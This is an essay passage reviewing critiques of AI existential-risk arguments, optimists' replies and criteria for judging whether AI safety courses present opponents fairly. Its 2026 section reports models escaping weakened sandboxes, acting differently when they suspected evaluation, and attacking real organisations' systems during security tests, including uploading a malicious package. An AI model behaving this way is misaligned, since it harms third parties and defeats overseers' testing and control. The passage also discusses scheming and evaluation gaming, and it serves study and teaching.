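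The claim that companies' warnings are advertising gives students only a reason to check what executives say, because a warning that benefits a company may still be true. Critics who make this claim also have to explain why companies would choose such a risky way to advertise. Swoboda and colleagues point out that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products, and that frightening voters about AI is likely to bring more regulation. Bender partly concedes the point about the panel, where David Krueger did sound as if he was holding AI companies responsible, and she suspects that this is what attracted Sanders.

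### The distraction argument, premise by premise

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the distraction argument from a *Nature* editorial, a blog post by the philosopher David Thorstad, and press reports about Gebru and others. It runs as follows:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - it increases hype and investment;
   - technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while arguing for self-regulation;
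   - AI companies frame public discussion around future risks;
   - political leaders concentrate their legislative proposals on possible future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms AI causes today.
3. Therefore it distracts from addressing those harms.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

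Funding for generative AI did grow nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they find no evidence that fear of extinction caused this. They think ChatGPT explains both the increase in funding and the fear. More investment could also pay for work on present harms.

Executives are prominent in policy debates, but academics, politicians and civil society groups also signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk. Executives had power and money before anyone discussed extinction. Swoboda and colleagues accept that lobbying for self-regulation can distract from present harms, but they attribute that lobbying to the ordinary pursuit of profit.

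They find little evidence that companies frame discussion around the future. When Google's Gemini produced biased and historically inaccurate images, for example, the company took the feature offline and its chief executive called the results unacceptable. They also cite whistleblowers who accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop staff from reporting safety risks to regulators. This argument is the weakest part of their reply, because an agreement that silences employees is little evidence of what a company says in its own publicity, and executives of AI companies did sign the statement on extinction.

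On legislation, they point to California Governor Gavin Newsom, who signed several bills on deepfakes and other present problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI also covered bias, fraud and job losses.

The second premise assumes that attention to one risk comes at the expense of another. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, which found that public interest in AI ethics had grown or held steady and that organizations working on it were still receiving money. They accept that some trade-offs are real. For example, removing biased and toxic material from training data may reduce present harms but not existential risk, so a developer has to decide how much effort to put into it. They conclude that the distraction claims are "largely unsupported", though talk of existential risk could cause some distraction.

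That verdict is reasonable for the evidence they had, which came mostly from American politics in 2023 and 2024. The evidence shows that present harms still received attention, but not how much they would have received if nobody had talked about extinction. Critics have the same difficulty showing that talk of extinction drew attention away. Bender and Hanna mention that one of Senator Chuck Schumer's nine AI forums dealt entirely with extinction and similar risks, but the other eight did not. Maréchal says that effective altruists are putting large sums into congressional primaries, fellowships and think tanks. To show that this spending comes at the expense of work on present harms, someone would have to find out where the money would otherwise have gone. Good Ventures might have spent its grant to BlueDot on fairness research, or on something unrelated to AI.

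The reconstruction also treats the benefit to companies as a step in the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Companies could gain from such talk even if it distracted nobody, so a course should not cite the verdict on this argument as a refutation of everything the critics say.

### Experiments on distraction

One version of the claim, that people who read about extinction worry less about present harms, is easy to test. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. They registered their hypotheses in advance and balanced the samples for ideology and gender.

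Participants read five headlines with opening lines about existential risks, immediate risks or benefits of AI, while a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes (capability), how likely these were within ten years (likelihood), and how much they would matter if they happened (impact).

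The table shows how the existential-risk headlines affected average ratings. The adjusted P values are the relevant ones because Hoes and Gilardi tested many hypotheses. By convention, a value below 0.05 is statistically significant.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
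| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm. Only one result suggests that they distracted people from immediate harm, a fall of 0.42 in its perceived impact in Study 2. The fall just missed statistical significance, and the larger Study 3 did not replicate it. Study 3 was not an exact replication, because it had no British participants and asked everyone to rate all the statements, whereas the earlier studies gave each person one statement of each kind. Still, the fall was probably due to chance. Participants in Study 3 also rated immediate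 harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

The experiments are strong evidence against the idea that a few alarming headlines make ordinary readers forget about bias or job losses. They are much weaker evidence about institutions, because a reader can rate both kinds of harm nine out of ten, but a foundation with one grant to award or a doctoral student looking for a topic has to choose. Five headlines are also far less exposure than years of news coverage or a 25-hour course. Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants to rank risks in the first two studies, and asked about support for AI policies in the second, but they base their test of distraction on the ratings.

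*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, says that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise, institutional agendas and regulators' attention. It contrasts the experiments with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas make documented harms less visible. The LessWrong essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites the same experiments but concludes that the distraction claim is simply untrue. A course that repeats this conclusion would be relying on online survey participants' ratings to answer a complaint about grants and legislation.

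People who want the public to care about AI risk may even do better by discussing present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, report that messages about extinction have not led to sustained public action, while concern rises when messages mention jobs, relationships or mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people. Like the headline experiments, this is evidence about public opinion and doesn't settle the question of money.

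### Safety as a question of power

Better data might remove the racial disparity from Rekognition, but someone would still have to decide whether the police may use it. Amazon told the ACLU that the testers had set a lower confidence threshold than it recommended for such a risky task. Dobbe and colleagues think more accurate testing could not settle this dispute, because the two sides disagreed about whose definition of safety should count. Amazon judged the service by the settings it had agreed with its customers, while the ACLU judged it by its possible effects on the people police search for, who had not agreed to anything.

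*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, the paper that opens a Stanford course on AI safety, turns this into a general argument in its 2021 version. Dobbe and colleagues compare "safe" to the word "heap" in the old puzzle about how many grains of sand make one. Some philosophers think an exact number exists and we merely don't know it. Dobbe and colleagues find a similar assumption in alignment research that treats human values as something a system can learn by observing what people do. They object that the relevant behavior may be hard to observe, and that observing it closely can amount to surveillance.

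Other philosophers think no correct number of grains makes a heap. Applied to values, this means no scheme can rank everyone's concerns, and people who hold this view often respond to a harmful system by refusing it altogether. Dobbe and colleagues doubt that refusal alone can show what a fairer society would build. A last group says a heap is whatever a community agrees to call one. Dobbe and colleagues place much fairness research in this group because it has produced many mathematical definitions of bias but leaves designers or the people affected to decide which should apply.

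Dobbe and colleagues borrow the term "hard choice" from the philosopher Ruth Chang for a choice between options that differ in kind, where neither is better but they are not equal. A developer may have to choose between a complex model that performs better and a simpler one whose decisions people can understand and challenge. No formula can settle that choice, so Dobbe and colleagues want the people affected to have ways to object at every stage, from defining the problem to running the finished system. People should be able to leave a system ("exit") and to change it ("voice"), and if they still disagree, developers should keep open the option of not building it. Because a few companies control much of AI research and infrastructure, Dobbe and colleagues also want democratic oversight strong enough to constrain them.

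An alignment researcher can reply that democratic oversight achieves little if nobody can make the system do what people decide. Dobbe and colleagues would accept part of this, since they call technical work necessary but not sufficient. Their proposal is harder to assess because it is a conceptual framework with no reported trial. It gives little guidance on who breaks a deadlock when one group wants a system and another wants it stopped.

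The paper also came partly from within AI safety research. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, an alignment group at Berkeley, funded one of the paper's three authors, and the acknowledgments include David Krueger, whom Bender and Hanna ridiculed on their podcast five years later.

### What a fair summary must contain

A fair summary separates the critics' four claims and gives the evidence for each. It names some of the people AI has harmed and mentions the smaller, task-specific systems Gebru wants instead of general-purpose models. It presents the distraction claim as one about institutions' money and agendas, and it includes the verdict of Swoboda and colleagues, the headline experiments and the limits of both. It gives the critics' reasons for thinking that companies gain from talk of extinction, and the reply that such talk invites regulation. It explains the argument about power well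 enough for a student to apply it to a system other than Rekognition.

At least one reading should be in a critic's own words, but the critics' skeptical claims need to be checked separately. On the podcast, Hanna dismissed Krueger's statement that leading AI companies use AI to write almost all their code. According to Infobae's "Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September", Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude had written more than 90 percent of the company's code contributions the previous month. A student who spots this mistake may dismiss the critics' other claims too, even though Okinya's working conditions do not depend on how much code Claude writes.

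The critics' argument concerns the whole syllabus, including how much time it gives to extinction, who benefits from that emphasis and who decides what "safe" means. A chapter on bias, or a shorter treatment such as the section on fairness in Hendrycks's textbook, is not enough to present that argument. It can show how a system disadvantages some groups, compare definitions of fairness and describe repairs without mentioning that anyone objects to the rest of the course, or that Gebru asks why we need chatbots at all. Coverage that treats bias purely as something to measure and reduce also adopts the technical definition of safety that Dobbe and colleagues dispute.

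## What empirical optimists argue

Empirical optimists expect AI to become very capable, and they treat alignment largely as a technical problem, an approach Dobbe and colleagues criticize. They disagree with the rest of the safety field about how hard that problem is. Several do alignment research, so a lecturer can't dismiss them as outsiders who haven't read the arguments.

Much of their writing responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and thinks AI is nearly certain to end humanity. Compared with him, many people who worry about AI count as optimists. Quintin Pope, who describes himself as an alignment insider, put the chance of doom at around 5 percent in 2023.

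### Training and evolution

Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, but people ended up wanting other things, including ice cream, which didn't exist at the time. Yudkowsky warns that engineers might similarly train an AI system hard for one goal and get a system that wants something else. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope (2023) answers that this analogy compares the wrong parts of evolution and AI training.

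Pope divides any learner into three levels. The top level sets how learning works, and is the genome in a person or the training code in an AI system. The middle level stores what the learner has learned, in the connections between brain cells or in a network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The bottom level is the momentary activity that applies this knowledge. Evolution can change only the genome, and each child has to learn nearly everything afresh. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, changes the weights in small steps so that the outputs score better. It therefore works directly on the level that holds a system's values.

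On this account, evolution gave people brains that reward sugar, salt and fat. A child born today learns to like ice cream because eating it triggers that reward. The child is a new learner with new training data, whereas the worry about AI concerns a single trained system in a new situation. Pope draws the practical lesson that developers shouldn't reward AI systems for bad actions. He admits that this isn't easy, because the reward often comes from another learned model, and its makers don't know exactly how that model works.

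Pope explains ice cream well, but the coin-collecting agent described earlier is harder for him to explain. Its developers trained the network directly, and it still learned the wrong goal. Moving the coin around during training would probably have fixed this, but someone has to think of it first, and human values leave room for many more such mix-ups than a video game does. A reader commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Pope's essay also objected that Pope seems to assume developers are trying to build an aligned system. His advice does not help if someone rewards bad actions on purpose.

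Yudkowsky also pictures all possible minds as a giant sphere, with humans in one tiny corner. Pope thinks this picture is misleading because few learning methods produce powerful minds and most of the training data comes from human text. He therefore expects AI systems built in the near future to resemble each other and humans more than the picture suggests.

Pope also rejects the comparison with computer security. In security, a defense that stops 99 percent of new attacks soon stops almost none, because attackers adapt to it. Gradient descent doesn't adapt to defeat its users, so an alignment method that works 99 percent of the time keeps working. Pope acknowledges that users will try to trick a model, and that a badly misaligned AI would itself be an adversary. The second exception is large because it is the case pessimists mainly worry about.

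*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) is the fullest recent statement of the optimists' case. It replies to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares say that a mature AI's preferences will be practically impossible to predict. Barnett and colleagues compare training to upbringing, and say that a person raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too.

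Yudkowsky and Soares list cases in which models blackmailed people, cheated at coding or praised Hitler, and take them as signs of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answer that these vices are human and rare. The first point is a better reply to the claim that the drives are alien than to the worry about danger, because a superintelligence with a human blackmailer's motives would still be dangerous. The rarity matters more to their case, and it depends on how often models have the chance to misbehave.

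### Reward and scheming

Alex Turner helped build the theory he now criticizes. In 2021 he and his colleagues published a mathematical model of an agent that pursues its goal perfectly. In environments with certain symmetries, such an agent tends to seek power under most of the goals it could have. Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* sets out five challenges to results of this kind and applies them to Turner's model. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), Turner says that he misdirected thousands of hours into such theorems because of a mistaken idea about reward.

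The mistaken idea, as Turner sees it, appears in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), one of the founding books of the field. Bostrom wrote that reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards, typically creates a system that tries to maximize its reward signal. A clever enough system would then seize control of the signal itself, a failure known as wireheading. Turner calls this nonsense. In one of the oldest methods, which closely resembles those developers use on language models, each update works like this:

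change in weights = step size × (reward − baseline) × direction that makes the action more likely

Training makes an action more likely if its reward is above a reference level, called the baseline, and less likely if its reward is below it. The reward controls how strongly training reinforces an action. The trained system doesn't have to know that the reward exists, let alone want it.

One critic pointed out in the comments on Turner's essay that many later methods replace the reward in this formula with an estimate of how an action affects all future reward, so designers are trying to get closer to true maximization. Another said that some successful game-playing programs already search directly for the moves that score best. A third compared Turner's reasoning to hoping that a rocket will reach the moon because the navigation equations contain errors. If a system doesn't pursue reward,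 it may pursue something equally bad. Turner's point still removes the specific prediction that wireheading is the normal result of training with rewards.

Turner also disputes an argument that training is likely to produce schemers, models that behave well in training to protect goals of their own. Carlsmith has set out a version based on counting goals. A benign model needs fairly specific goals to behave well, while a schemer could have almost any goal and still behave well for now. On this argument, training should usually produce a schemer because more goals are compatible with scheming. Turner, following Nora Belrose and Pope, objects that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never learn anything general, since nearly all the functions that fit a set of training examples give wrong answers to new ones. Yet a network trained on 992 addition problems learned to add numbers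 that were not in its training data.

A critical comment defends the counting argument. It argues that researchers spent decades selecting methods that generalize, and that when a model fails to generalize, they add data until it succeeds, which they couldn't do after a failure that killed everyone. But the comment defends the argument only as a starting assumption for people who don't know what training will produce. That is a much weaker claim than saying the argument gives us reason to expect scheming.

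Turner limits his claims to models that learn mostly by predicting text and then get a light round of training on human feedback, and he says he is not giving a positive argument that alignment is easy. A commenter asked about training a powerful system for a very long time on rewards for results, until it learns to pursue outcomes in all sorts of circumstances. Turner answered that this "could be a very bad idea", though he didn't think it would obviously lead to doom. Developers have since moved some way in that direction by training agents to complete long tasks. A course that assigns the essay without this exchange would make Turner seem more reassuring about today's systems than he was.

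### Specifying human values

In the film *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom floods the room. Soares called this a fairly realistic picture of AI in a 2017 talk, because Mickey's instruction leaves out most of what he cares about. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, points out that GPT-4 generally does what its user means. He thinks MIRI should therefore conclude that alignment is somewhat easier than it expected.

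Barnett's argument depends on the difference between understanding human values, stating them, and caring about them. A system understands them if it can predict what people want, and it states them if it tells people openly and reliably which outcomes are good. Barnett agrees that MIRI always expected a superintelligence to understand human values, and he does not claim that GPT-4 cares about them. He argues that stating them once looked extremely difficult because they are so complex, but that anyone can now ask a model whether an outcome is good and get an answer about as sensible as an average person's.

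The usual reply is that the hard part was always getting an AI to care about human values. Soares has said that most of the problem is getting a powerful mind to pursue any chosen goal, and that choosing the goal is the smaller part. Barnett responds by quoting older MIRI texts that present both parts as hard, and I think they support him.

 

Rob Bensinger of MIRI has conceded part of this argument, saying that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to be so good at language so early, and that this changes some of their models of AI.

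A second reply is that a judge as sensible as an average person is good enough for ordinary questions, but a very powerful system searching for whatever the judge rates highest might find strange outcomes that the judge rates wrongly, much as a clever taxpayer finds a loophole in a reasonable law. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a page of brief posts, Barnett grants a related point, that an easily aligned GPT-4 does not imply that systems smarter than people will be easy to align. He still considers the evidence significant, partly because judging an answer is usually easier than producing one.

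### From current models to stronger ones

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also teaches AI safety, assumes in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) that future systems will be, to a significant extent, scaled-up versions of today's. If he is right, researchers can develop and test safety methods on current models and expect the lessons to carry over. He therefore doubts any method that shows no sign of working on today's models.

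Barak also wants less from alignment than some researchers do, because he does not require an AI system to love humanity. He wants it to follow a detailed specification, as a doctor follows a professional code, and to fill the gaps with what a jury of ordinary people would find reasonable. He says nobody yet knows how to make systems comply reliably when an adversary supplies part of their input.

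Barak even thinks humanity could survive a misaligned superintelligence, because the damage an agent can do depends on its power relative to others. North Korea's present arsenal might have let it rule the world 200 years ago, but today it is poor and isolated. Barak expects society to cope as long as aligned systems have more resources than misaligned ones. This is hard to reconcile with Pope's point that AI systems will resemble each other. If developers use similar methods and data, a flaw in one superintelligence may be present in the others too.

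Barnett and colleagues add that developers can fix problems as they appear, as engineers did with cars and planes. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that engineers have to align a system before it can kill everyone, and that their methods must work on the first try once it can. Barnett and colleagues see no sharp line between those two stages. They say Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but too weak to take over the world, and that AI systems will spend time in the same middle range, where people can observe faults and correct them.

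The standard reply to all four arguments is that good behavior in a weak or watched system is poor evidence of how a more powerful one would behave. Bostrom called this danger a "treacherous turn" in 2014. Systems might become safer as they became smarter, until one was powerful enough to gain by turning on people. That system need not have been pretending earlier. An AI system with the goal of pleasing its sponsor might behave helpfully for years, then become smart enough to realize that it could achieve this goal more effectively by implanting electrodes in the sponsor's brain.

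Passing a safety test can be much weaker evidence of alignment if a misaligned model can recognize the test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone thinks a model is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned, and that an aligned model passes the test 95 percent of the time. If a misaligned model can't recognize the test and passes only 30 percent of the time, a pass raises the probability of alignment from 50 to 76 percent. If a misaligned model recognizes the test and passes 90 percent of the time, a pass raises the probability to only 51 percent.

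Barnett and colleagues object that this kind of suspicion could be used to condemn anyone. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be planning to poison everybody, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence. The comparison is partly fair, and it gives pessimists a reason to say what evidence would change their minds. But people trust the coworker because they have long experience with other humans, including ones with the power to do harm. They have only a few years' experience with language models and none with superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares also note that companies trained the models until they acted friendly, whereas nobody trained the coworker that way.

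### The evidence from 2026

Anthropic's sandbox tests are encouraging for the optimists. A sandbox is a closed-off environment where a program can run without affecting anything outside. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 was less likely than before to get out. According to Help Net Security's "Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior" (2026), when Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox, the new model used credentials or files from outside it in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Claude Mythos 5. This drop of more than 90 percent is the sort of progress that Barnett and colleagues expect when developers find a fault and correct it.

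However, the model may often have suspected that it was being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran its own evaluation on a pre-release version. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The model may not have believed this, and Anthropic's test was a different one, so the figure does not show that the model stayed in the sandbox because it thought it was being watched. But it means 3.1 percent cannot safely be treated as the rate for ordinary use.

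A narrower measure is whether a model's suspicion that it was being tested affected what it did. Anthropic had an investigator examine readings of the model's internal states during its behavioral audits, and a judge then scored each transcript. In a LessWrong post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that awareness of a test affected a concrete choice in 43 percent of the Mythos 5.2 transcripts, up from between 32 and 36 percent for three earlier models. The post criticizes Anthropic for saying almost nothing about whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, neither side can tell how much of the improvement is real.

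Models can also behave worse when they believe they are being tested. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into other organizations' real computer systems during security tests. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the behavior to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task.

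Neither side's account fully explains these faults. The models weren't following a secret plan against humanity, and Barnett and colleagues can fairly say that reckless pursuit of a task resembles faults people already knew about. But nobody had asked the models to attack real organizations, and they explained away the signs that they were doing so. This behavior fails Barak's standard of "reasonable compliance", which is less demanding than loving humanity.

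The incidents also show how much estimates of rarity depend on which transcripts one counts. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious as the four, but most of those transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to do anything similar. Mythos 5 had many more chances in a separate AISI test, where the testers had deliberately switched on internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that it took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs, about a fifth. Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off, so this isn't the rate for customers, but it is more useful for judging what a capable model does when it gets the chance.

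Developers rely on a version of Barak's assumption. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that experience with earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in newer ones. It acknowledges that a model's abilities or inclinations might change suddenly with scale, and that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. The evidence so far supports the claim that developers can reduce a known fault quickly. It gives much less support to the claim that a stronger system will keep behaving well when nobody is watching, and AISI states that alignment is not solved.

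### Optimism and accelerationism

Accelerationists want AI development to go faster. This is a policy preference, while optimism is a belief about how hard alignment is, and neither implies the other. Someone who thinks alignment is very hard may still want to speed up because they fear a rival country more than they fear AI. An optimist may want to slow down because they consider even a 5 percent chance of doom far too high.

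Barak says that safety "will not be solved on its own". He writes that commercial aviation took 50 years to cut its death rate per kilometer roughly a hundredfold, and that AI developers don't have that long. He wants them to reserve a fixed and sufficiently high share of computing power for safety. Turner opposes laws that treat scheming as a probable outcome, but he would keep testing models for it and wants decisive countermeasures if anyone observes a system seeking power by itself. He also worries about states misusing AI and about competition pushing companies to automate their decisions.

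Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu are closer to accelerationism. Their essay, published on the website of their company, Mechanize, opens by noting that critics say their work will destroy the world. Students should know that the three have a stake in the answer. But the essay argues only that the case for near-certain extinction is bad, not that AI development should speed up. Hendrycks's textbook discusses accelerationists, who want faster progress, but that discussion can't substitute for the arguments of people who think alignment is tractable.

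### What a fair summary must contain

A fair summary makes clear that optimists expect very capable AI and that some of them still see a serious risk. It explains Pope's three levels well enough for a student to say why the ice cream example may be a poor guide to AI training, then tests that explanation on a case like the coin. It includes which kind of training Turner was writing about and what he conceded about other kinds. It distinguishes between understanding, specifying and caring, and it presents Barak's assumption together with his view that safety needs a lot of work.

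The reply about weak and watched systems belongs next to these arguments, along with the optimists' answer to it. Evidence from models needs a date, the model's name and the test conditions, because quoting only the 3.1 percent or only the 9 runs in 43 could make either side look foolish. Optimists' arguments about training also barely address misuse. Barak is an exception, since he thinks detecting people who try to misuse a model matters more than refusing their requests.

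The label "skeptic" can mislead students. LessWrong's index page *AI Risk Skepticism* lists Pope and Turner alongside Grace, although Pope expects current methods to go further than Yudkowsky does. Careless summaries can misrepresent pessimists too. Barnett warns readers not to claim that MIRI thought an advanced AI would fail to understand human values, and a course that taught his argument that way would replace one strawman with another.

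Among the optimists' own writings, Pope's essay is long and technical. One reader without a background in machine learning found it very helpful but had to write a summary to get through it. The passage on ice cream works well as an extract. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* is easier and more recent, but it responds to the most extreme pessimists, so students who read it should also read someone who, like Carlsmith, argues that the risk is real and gives a probability for each step of the argument.

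## How to test whether a course gives opponents a fair hearing

A teacher who knows what the opponents argue still has to decide whether to present their views as possibly right or as mistaken. Philosophers of education have debated this kind of choice for decades, though mostly in the context of schools.

### When to teach a question as open

The best-known rule is the epistemic criterion, which Michael Hand defended in a 2008 article. Under this rule, a teacher should present a question as open when people can hold opposing answers to it without going against reason. Bryan Warnick and Spencer Smith explain that the teacher endorses an answer if it is the only reasonable one, which is called directive teaching, and stays neutral if several are reasonable. Hand thinks the main aim of education is rational thought. Treating a settled question as open encourages students to disregard evidence,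 and treating an open question as settled encourages them to claim more than the evidence supports. Hand still defends the rule in *Revisited* (2025), after surveying the objections to it.

A simpler rule would call a question open if enough people disagree about it, but nobody can say how many are enough. The rule would also count the Holocaust as controversial, because some people deny it. An AI course that followed the rule might have to treat whether AI is still improving as an open question.

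By Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy's "politically authentic" criterion, a question is open if it is being contested in politics, for example on ballots, in courts or in legislatures. The criterion works well for policy questions. Whether to regulate the most capable models counts as open, because legislators pass bills about it and governors veto them. The criterion works badly for the dispute between Pope and Yudkowsky about evolution and training, which will never be on a ballot even though the case for catastrophe partly depends on it.

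Another approach is to settle scientific questions by science and moral ones by agreement in the community. Whether catastrophe should take priority over AI's other harms is partly a moral question, and no community has agreed on an answer, so the question stays open under this approach, as it does under Hand's.

It also matters who is disagreeing. U.S. Intellectual History Blog summarizes an account by a scholar named Robertson, who distinguishes disputes among experts from disputes between experts and much of the public. Controversy is greatest when experts disagree with each other, the public has a stake in the answer and people feel strongly about it. The dispute over the risk of AI catastrophe meets all three conditions. Narayanan, Melanie Mitchell, Barak and Turner are experts too, although safety researchers may be tempted to see the dispute as one between experts like themselves and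 the public. The argument about whether training tends to produce schemers is mostly among experts.

Tillson (2023), in *On Deciding The Aims and Content of Public Schooling*, defends both the epistemic criterion and a "momentousness criterion", which concerns how much a subject matters. He rejects the view of some liberals that both should be limited to what politically reasonable citizens can accept. Supporters of the catastrophe claim can fairly use momentousness to justify spending a whole course on extinction, but a question's importance isn't evidence for either answer. If it matters enormously whether AI will kill everyone, then good reasons to think it won't are also enormously important.

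Hand's rule suits AI safety courses best, if the teacher applies it to one claim at a time. It is settled that AI has improved a great deal, and the coin-collecting agent is enough to show that training can produce a wrong goal. Reasonable people still disagree about how quickly AI will change the world, whether a much stronger system would keep behaving well, and whether catastrophe deserves priority. A lecturer can therefore correct a student who thinks progress has stopped, but should not correct one who thinks people will probably keep control.

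Strict neutrality on the open questions is a lot to ask of people who wrote a course because they have an answer. The "soft-directive" teaching that Warnick and Smith propose is more realistic here. The teacher argues for a view but takes opposing reasons seriously. Adults who sign up for an AI safety course can cope with a teacher who takes a side, provided they also get to read the other side.

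### Seven questions to ask

A rater should apply the test below separately to the skeptics, the normal-technology view, the present-harms critics and the empirical optimists, because a course can present one fairly and leave out another.

The rater also needs a rule for which readings count as opposing. A reading counts if the assigned part argues that one of the four premises (capability, misalignment, oversight, misuse) is false or unlikely, or that catastrophe should not have priority. A text that only disputes which kind of catastrophe would come first, or only explains how a system works, does not count.

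1. Is the view present? Someone who holds it should be able to recognize it. A sentence beginning "some people think" is usually not enough.
2. Is it core reading or optional?
3. Is the source first-hand? A summary can be accurate, but students can't check it against anything if the original isn't there.
4. Is it the strongest version? The rater compares the assigned text with the best one available. For the normal-technology view, that means an account of how people would keep control as well as the claim that AI spreads slowly.
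5. Who has the last word? A reply to an objection is perfectly fair. The rater should worry if the course's own side always replies last, or if the opponents never get to answer the reply.
6. Does the course assess students on it? An exercise, an essay or a stated learning objective should require them to argue the opposing view well, and not only to rebut it.
7. Is it still what its holders say? Eric Schmidt's confidence in 2016 that people would simply turn the computers off is a poor guide to what he thought in 2023.

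The first three questions matter most, so the answers can't simply be added up into a score. If a course leaves a view out, most of the other questions don't apply. If it assigns core reading by the view's own proponents, students have some protection against the course's other faults, because they can notice when a lecturer misdescribes what they have just read. The first three questions are also the quickest to answer, since a rater can usually answer them from the syllabus.

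A course can be fair without giving opponents half the readings. A sensible minimum would be one core reading written by an opponent for each major claim that is still open, which means three or four texts for most courses.

### The 2022 alignment curriculum

Richard Ngo's *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum* is useful for practice because it includes its readings, exercises and discussion prompts in full. Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, compiled it for an eight-week course followed by a project. Groups of four to six people met for 90 minutes each week after about two hours of preparation. The copy from late 2022 is marked obsolete, but student groups keep using old copies.

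Ngo says the first half of the course explores the motivations and arguments behind the field, and the second half covers technical proposals. Objections to the basic concern therefore belong mainly in weeks 1 to 3. Those weeks have 14 core readings: five on AGI, four on how AI systems could acquire the wrong goals, and five on how that could lead to catastrophe. Ngo estimates that they take 265 minutes to read.

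None of the 14 argues against the concern. They include four background claims by Soares, a chapter from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and "What failure looks like", in which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes two ways humanity could gradually lose control. The most neutral is Rich Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson", a short essay that is not about danger and argues that general methods using a lot of computing power beat methods that rely on human design. Ngo, Christiano and the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt wrote seven of the 14 between them, so students hear from fewer people than the length of the list suggests.

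The later weeks don't change the result. For each week, the table lists the number of core readings and the material that comes closest to an opposing view.

| Week | Core readings | Closest approach to an opposing view |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Artificial general intelligence | 5 | A prompt asking how the AGI hypothesis could be false |
| 2. Goals and misalignment | 4 | A prompt asking how far humans are misaligned with evolution |
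| 3. Threat models | 5 | An exercise on what stops companies from behaving catastrophically |
| 4. Learning from humans | 3 | An exercise asking why learning human preferences ever works in practice |
| 5. Decomposing tasks | 5 | A reading on a flaw in one safety technique |
| 6. Interpretability | 5 | A prompt asking how a theory of neural networks might be false |
| 7. Agent foundations, governance, careers | 5 | An exercise on how well humanity has handled nuclear weapons and pandemics |

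That makes 32 core readings, none of them opposing. One of the 32, in week 4, is a set of four blog posts. The optional week 0 has five more readings, which introduce machine learning. The "Learn More" list at the end is mainly for people who want the skills to do alignment research, and has headings for Python, machine-learning courses and textbooks.

The reading in week 5 shows why the rule about what counts is necessary. It criticizes debate, a technique in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. A dishonest system might win by making an argument so complicated that nobody can find the mistake. This is a real objection to something the course teaches, but it makes AI look harder to control, so it doesn't support the skeptics or the optimists.

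### Disagreement among people who expect upheaval

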